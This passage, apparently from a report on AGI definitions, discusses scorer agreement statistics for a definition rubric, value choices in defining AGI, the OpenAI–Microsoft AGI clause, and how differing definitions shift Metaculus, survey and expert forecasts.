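Kappa matters most when one mark is very common. If both scorers mark 90% of cells "partial" and split the rest evenly between "high" and "low", they would agree on about 82% of cells by chance, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.19. DAF-AGI risks this problem because "partial" is already its most common mark. Without the invented performance definition, chance agreement on the table rises to 52%, and the same 72% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.42.

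Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. But "high" against "partial" is a smaller disagreement than "high" against "low", so ordered levels need a *weighted kappa*. The simplest version counts a one-level gap as 1 and a two-level gap as 2, then compares the average gap with the one expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed average gap) / (average gap expected by chance)

With these totals, the average gap expected by chance is 0.704. The table shows two ways the scorers could differ on 7 of the 25 marks while both keep the same totals.

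| | Mostly small disagreements | Mostly large disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that match | 18 | 18 |
| One level apart | 6 | 2 |
| Two levels apart | 1 | 5 |
| Average gap | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Only the weighted version shows that the scorers in the last column disagree much more seriously. Some researchers square the gaps, which penalises large ones more heavily. Researchers should choose the weighting before anyone sees the marks, because it can change the result a lot.

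Twenty-five marks are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 0.53 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.83, even if we treat every mark as independent. A tester would need more than 200 marks, or about 43 definitions, to narrow the interval to about 0.1 either way.

### How to run the test

A test of DAF-AGI, or of the grades for breadth and consistency, could go as follows.

1. Somebody other than the rubric's author collects the definitions. They should include undemanding, strict and badly written ones, so that every level gets used.
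2. At least three scorers practise on a few definitions that won't count. They should come from different backgrounds, such as an AI company, a university and a law firm, and disclose their interests.
3. Each scorer gets the exact text of the definitions and the rules, but nobody else's marks.
4. Working alone, the scorers mark every criterion and copy out the words that decided each mark.
5. The tester calculates raw agreement and weighted kappa for each pair of scorers and each criterion. A single overall figure could hide one criterion on which nobody agrees.
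6. The scorers discuss their mismatches and clarify the rules, then test the new rules on definitions they haven't seen.

Step 6 needs new definitions because scorers who have just argued about the Charter will agree about it. If the scorers give intervals, as in the table of eight definitions, the tester should compare their mildest readings with each other and do the same with their strictest readings.

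The words the scorers copied in step 4 help to sort the mismatches by cause. If the scorers relied on different sentences, one of them probably missed something. If they relied on the same sentence but the rules didn't cover it, as with the Charter's "highly autonomous", a clearer rule should help. For example, the rule for "partial" on C3 could add "or states a position without a condition that a judge could check".

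Sometimes scorers agree on what the text means and what the rule requires, but one of them thinks the rule is wrong. A trade unionist might object to a rubric that gives a definition high marks whether or not it covers care work. Rewriting the rule can make both scorers give the same mark, but it won't settle whether care work should count. A high kappa can even hide this kind of dispute, because scorers trained on the same rules also apply the same values.

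### Value choices in definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of AGI contains such choices. Intelligence is what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another such concept. Calling somebody healthy describes their body but also implies that their condition is good, and people with different values draw the boundary in different places. Defining intelligence likewise involves deciding which behaviour is worth having. Because people are trying to build AGI, a definition of it also suggests what is worth building.

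Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find these choices throughout the literature. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people value. In 2023, two AI researchers wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the researchers didn't explain why they treated arithmetic and accuracy as less important.

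Other choices are harder to notice. Most tests examine one system working alone, although people solve most large problems in groups. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves any goal, but a test could instead count the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. This choice could lead developers to build very different machines, because Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a system that carries out any order, while the alternative rewards one that might object.

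The strongest reply is that people can agree to use a definition so that they can compare systems consistently, without believing it is the only correct one, just as they can measure a room in metres without believing that metres are inherently better than feet. Morris and colleagues give this kind of reason for their levels. Someone who thinks physical work is important can still accept that a system has reached a level that doesn't require it. On this view, choosing a definition involves values, but checking whether a system meets it is mostly factual.

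Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that a common standard always serves some purpose, and the best standard for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risk. Standards also change what they measure, as when universities reorganise themselves to rise in rankings or AI companies work towards benchmarks. Morris and colleagues were inspired by the car industry's levels of automation, which critics say seem technical but promoted one vision of future transport over others.

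This answer shows that adopting a standard is not neutral, but most of the reply still holds. Two people who disagree on whether the Charter is a good definition can still agree on whether a system meets it, provided someone has specified what it leaves undefined. They can also publish results for several definitions, which makes it harder for any one to become the default. The argument is strongest when a single definition decides who gets money or rights, because its value choices then bind people who don't share them.

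(The vocabulary here is confusing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the shared-standard view "deflationary", because it claims to make no deep assumptions about intelligence. Aguilera Briones uses "deflationary" for the position of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, because they reject a single definition. DAF-AGI gives that position a low mark on C1 and no marks on the rest, which reflects the rubric's own preference for definitions that can settle disputes.)

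### Who decides: OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, money and rights depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. Because only OpenAI could declare that this had happened, Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had also written the definition and would benefit from declaring that AGI had been achieved.

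It is unclear which definition applied. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract used almost exactly the Charter's wording. But Willison quotes a news report about a 2023 agreement, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits, about $100 billion, owed to its earliest investors.

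Under DAF-AGI, the profit definition would probably get a high mark for its reference standard, because $100 billion is an exact threshold. It would get low marks for generality and autonomy, since one narrow product could earn the money. Its clarity is also limited, because whether a system is "able to generate" such profits is a forecast, and two accountants could disagree about it.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced the terms that introduced the independent expert panel. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced further changes to the agreement on 27 April 2026.

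| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or until 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap, regardless of technological progress |
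| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

The panel reduced the conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer end its payments just by declaring AGI. But OpenAI still decided whether to make a declaration, and a panel's independence doesn't make the definition clearer. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would use. In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but described neither. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would judge work or profits, and nobody seems to have tested whether its members would agree.

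Willison concluded in April 2026 that the clause was dead, as did The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. That is reasonable for the payments and for the rights to models and products, which now have fixed end dates. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reported that the panel no longer exists, but the companies' statements mention neither the panel nor AGI, so they don't confirm this.

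The companies haven't said that they gave up because nobody could apply the definition. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. The fixed dates still remove a source of uncertainty for both sides.

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their definition when it became inconvenient, but a government that copies a company's definition into its laws can't take part in such negotiations. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where the 19 countries in a regional index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. The preprint recommends that countries keep the ability to challenge a borrowed definition, certify systems themselves and refuse later revisions, which requires trained scorers but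 no data centres. It doesn't recommend that each country write its own definition.

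## How the choice of definition moves a forecast

A government that adopts a definition of AGI will probably want to know when a system could meet it. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters have different beliefs about AI and partly because they define AGI differently. Two forecasters can separate these causes if each estimates when a system will meet the other's definition as well as their own. In an invented example, Mia expects AGI in 2029 and Karl expects it in 2045.

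| | Mia's definition | Karl's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's forecast | 2029 | 2043 |
| Karl's forecast | 2031 | 2045 |

Mia's and Karl's forecasts differ by two years under either definition, so only 2 of the 16 years between their original dates come from disagreement about AI progress, and the other 14 come from using different definitions. If Mia had answered 2029 for both definitions and Karl 2045 for both, the whole disagreement would have been about AI progress.

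Forecasters rarely fill in all four cells, but some fill in a row. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. It then gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. Adding the two medians gives a rough date in the mid-2040s for the second event. In the template's terms, the second forecast changes the conditions from "able" to "deployed", and its date is about a decade later even though q falls from 90% to 50%.

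### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI that anyone can answer. The older one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It originally asked about "the first Artificial General Intelligence", as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows. The other is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on a play-money prediction market, lists its conditions. Each Metaculus question requires one system to meet every condition in its column.

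| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask it |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd puzzles, which ask what an ambiguous word refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a question set by Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90% on average |
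| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer |
| Game or physical task | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours' worth of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, given a suitable robot body |
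| Unity | Be integrated enough to explain its own answers and report its progress | The same |
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person finds all the tasks easy | At least some people can do all the tasks |

The earlier steps give these scores.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | G.3, with no physical tasks | G.3–G.4, with one physical task |
| Consistency across abilities | C.4 on its four tests, C.0 outside them | C.3 on its four tests, C.0 outside them |
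| Consistency across attempts | R.1–R.3: "reliably", with no rate | R.1 for the conversation and the model car |

The upper end of G.4 for the second question reflects its Turing test, since a hostile judge with two hours can ask about almost anything. Its R.1 is lower than the wording suggests. Although the question asks for a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test, a single demonstration is enough to settle that condition. The 90% requirement for programming doesn't raise the R score either, because it measures the share of problems solved, not how often the system succeeds on repeated tries at the same problem.

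A system might meet the criteria of the second question without meeting those of the first, despite the word "weakly" in the first. The weak question limits how much the system may practise, much as Chollet's definition does, and the second does not. A system could therefore build the car and still need 500 hours to learn Montezuma's Revenge. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of that game and the requirement for a unified system.

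The next table shows the median date for each question at three points in time. The July values come from Metaculus' list of AGI questions that month.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 years |

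About 1,800 people have forecast the first question and 1,900 the second. Many probably answered both, so each row roughly shows how a change of definition affects one crowd's forecast. The change moves the date by three to six years.

Each column shows forecasts for one definition at different times. Between July and October 2026, the median for the first general AI system moved almost two years earlier. The conditions stayed the same, so wording can't explain the change. Over a longer period, the changes are much larger. The Decoder reported that the median for the weak question was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year later moved to January 2026. On Metaculus, changes of mind about AI have therefore moved forecasts more than the choice between these two definitions has.

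The forecast for each question also covers a wide range of dates. In October 2026, the middle half of the probability for the first general AI system ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the weak question it ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. Some of those forecasts may be old. But a forecaster could also think that an existing system qualifies, because the question uses the date the system was first publicly described, even if the ruling comes later.

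Meeting the conditions wouldn't end the argument about AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the system that settles the stronger question to be AGI. The market is tiny and depends on one person's judgment, but the C.0 outside the four tests supports the same conclusion.

### Every task and every occupation

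Forecasts differ much more between two definitions that look almost identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. One group forecast *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast *full automation of labor*, which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

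A fourth round of the survey used the same questions in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its results. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

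The two definitions get the same entries in the template. Both get G.5 with physical work included, C.4 because "every" and "any" allow no gaps, and R.0–R.3 because neither gives a success rate. They also share a comparison group, a cost condition and a rule about feasibility. The only difference is that one divides human work into tasks and the other into occupations, which shouldn't matter when q is 100%.

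The two forecasts are also in the wrong order. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should come first or at the same time. The survey assigned the questions to different random groups (1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations), so no single researcher had to contradict themselves. But random groups this large shouldn't differ by 69 years unless the difference between the questions caused it.

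Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and suggest several possibilities:

- **Disruption.** Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This could explain part of the gap, though it would take a lot of expected disruption. Suppose undisturbed science had an 80% chance of automating every occupation by 2116. Respondents would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that stopped it for good, in order to bring the 80% down to 50%.
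- **Examples.** Before the question about all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases first could easily push the final answer later.
- **Physical work.** People may picture hands when they read "occupation" and a computer when they read "task". The jobs they named as likely to be last count somewhat against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves more physical work, had 56.
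- **Adoption.** People may have forecast when employers would use the machines, despite the instruction. There is some evidence that careful readers make this mistake, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the same question as requiring "economic deployment".

Examples and adoption seem the most likely of the four, but only an experiment that changed them one at a time could confirm this.

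Another result from the survey suggests that forecasts for "every task" aren't solid either. Researchers asked about single tasks put the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, or about 2050. That is three years after the date for doing every task better than people. (A respondent could defend this by saying that people haven't solved those problems, so machines needn't solve them to be better.)

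The form of the answer also affects the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents, chosen at random, received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first half gave a 50% chance within 17 years (by about 2040), and the second half within 34 years (by about 2057). Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

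The published year also depends on statistical choices. Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment. The choice of curve probably matters most for distant dates. People who were given fixed years usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years ahead, so their curves had to extend well past the years they were asked about.

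The survey is still good evidence that researchers changed their minds about AI, because the forecast date for AI being able to do every task fell from 2061 in the first survey in 2016 to 2042 in the latest, while the wording stayed much the same. But only about 10% of the people invited to the latest round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026.

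### Why 2050 is hard to compare with 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting world events. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes the institute's definition of AGI as requiring AI to outperform the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

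It would be easy to set 2050 beside Metaculus' November 2030 and conclude that experts are 20 years more cautious than the public. But at least five things differ besides the people:

- The institute's comparison group is the top tenth of professionals, while the Metaculus conditions are mostly exam scores.
- The institute sets a limit on cost, and Metaculus doesn't.
- Metaculus requires a physical task, and the institute excludes physical work. This difference should make the institute's date earlier.
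- The institute's panel answered in spring. In July, the Metaculus median was still October 2032.
- The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and specifically that most of the panel will by then agree that it exists. The median chance of that was 80%.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and its median estimate of the chance of that is about 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, though multiplying two medians is only an approximation. The overall chance reaches 50% in a later year, when the chance assuming arrival this century is 62.5%. Metaculus' dates don't assume that AGI arrives this century.

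In the institute's survey, experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their forecasts differed by three years. Two groups are limited evidence, but this suggests that the definition and the conditions explain more of the 20-year difference than expertise does.

Researchers still disagree about AGI when they are given the same definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews survey from October 2026, in which 103 AI researchers received one definition: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it was impossible. They disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though they could examine the same systems. Some may know those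 systems better than others, but much of this disagreement could still come from different readings of the definition, which doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be or how often the system must succeed.

### Hard cases and who settles them

Writers of forecasting questions have to decide in advance what happens in borderline cases. Matthew Barnett, whose earlier question had the minimum of 75% in every subject, later called it out of date and replaced it with a single Turing test that he considered a clearer definition of AGI. The test must be *long*, *informed* and *adversarial*:

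- It lasts at least two hours.
- The judges and the human participants all have expert knowledge of AI and of how it tends to fail.
- The judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, at least five judges would each have to rank it above at least one person.

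Barnett's question replaces a list of abilities with judges who look for the system's worst one. An expert who knows that a system forgets earlier conversations or miscounts objects will test for that, so the result depends heavily on the system's lowest score. The question therefore requires more consistency across abilities than the four-test questions, at least for abilities that show up in conversation. One drawback is that a single pass is enough, so the question gets only R.1. Another is that a system has to hide whatever it does better than people, because multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly, for example, would reveal that it is an AI.

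The choice of judge can matter as much as the test. Metaculus' administrators settle Barnett's question and try to exclude tests with cheating or conflicts of interest. A "confident credible statement" from the system's developers can settle either of the two older questions. If somebody disputes a claim on the weak question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Such a panel is one of three ways to settle the other question, and whichever comes first counts. A company with an interest in the answer could therefore end that question early by making a statement before the panel met, unless the administrators found the statement not credible.

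Leaving the decision to outside experts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The Manifold market on weak AGI required "industry experts" to agree, and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. When a panel's opinion settles the question, as it does at the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters are partly predicting that opinion. If the panel kept raising its standard, it could declare AGI later even if AI developed no differently.

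A question writer can also avoid judgment altogether by asking about a public act. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. Anyone could check that answer, but it is better evidence of what OpenAI says publicly than of what GPT-5 is.

### Forecasting narrower events

The usual alternative to forecasting AGI is to forecast specific results, which arrive sooner and are less open to dispute. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared such forecasts with what happened.

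| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
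| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Surveyed researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though the proof awaits formal validation |

All four forecasts were too slow, and people could find that out within two years. Todd says he made his early errors partly because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to fall back towards the older trend, and that he has since corrected this. Nobody can learn from their errors that quickly with a forecast of AGI in 2050. Even "AGI 2027", the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, will be hard to check because, as Lee notes, it comes without a definition. The report does grade its past predictions every year, and it counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

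Forecasts of narrower events leave out what made people ask about AGI. FrontierMath scores rose far faster than forecasters expected, but AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters had predicted. Someone who wanted to know about jobs would have learned little from the FrontierMath scores.

Narrow forecasts also aren't enough to forecast a general system. Suppose a definition requires five abilities, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all five by then is about 3% (0.5⁵) if they arrive independently and 50% if they always arrive together. Separate forecasts don't show which case is closer to the truth, so the combination needs its own forecast.

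Some people therefore choose an event that is concrete but very broad. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, proposes a *self-sufficient AI population*: AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they run on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thought in January 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She argues that phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" let people agree without noticing that they imagine different futures. Her target makes this disagreement visible, since by her account many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd.

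Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since machines that could run power plants would not meet it if people still ran all the plants. She accepts this because she expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain quickly once they can. It will also be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached. She expects a period when nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable, and nobody can run a test that would settle the question.

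Which event to forecast depends on the decision the forecast is for. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey objected that AI could kill everyone before it could do every task or every occupation, so neither date shows how long people have to prevent that. Someone planning a pension system would care more about a later event, when employers adopt the machines, than about when a laboratory could build them.

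### Reading or writing an AGI forecast

1. Copy out the definition and fill in the template. If the forecast has no definition, treat it as unscorable instead of guessing one.
2. Check what the date represents. It could be a median, an average or the single most likely year, and it could assume that AGI arrives at all. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question shows an "expected" date of 2036, and an average like this is usually later than the median because a few people expect a very long wait.
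3. Note who answered and when. In 2026, three months were enough to move a median by two years.
4. Read the instructions and the questions that came before. A writer should give half the respondents fixed years and the other half fixed probabilities, and publish both results.
5. Compare forecasts that share either the people or the definition. If they share neither, ask the forecasters to fill in the four cells that Mia and Karl did.
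6. Name the judge in advance, and state what happens if a test turns out to be flawed, a benchmark disappears or a developer simply announces success.
7. Add a few narrower events that will settle within a year or two, chosen because they should happen first if the AGI forecast is right.
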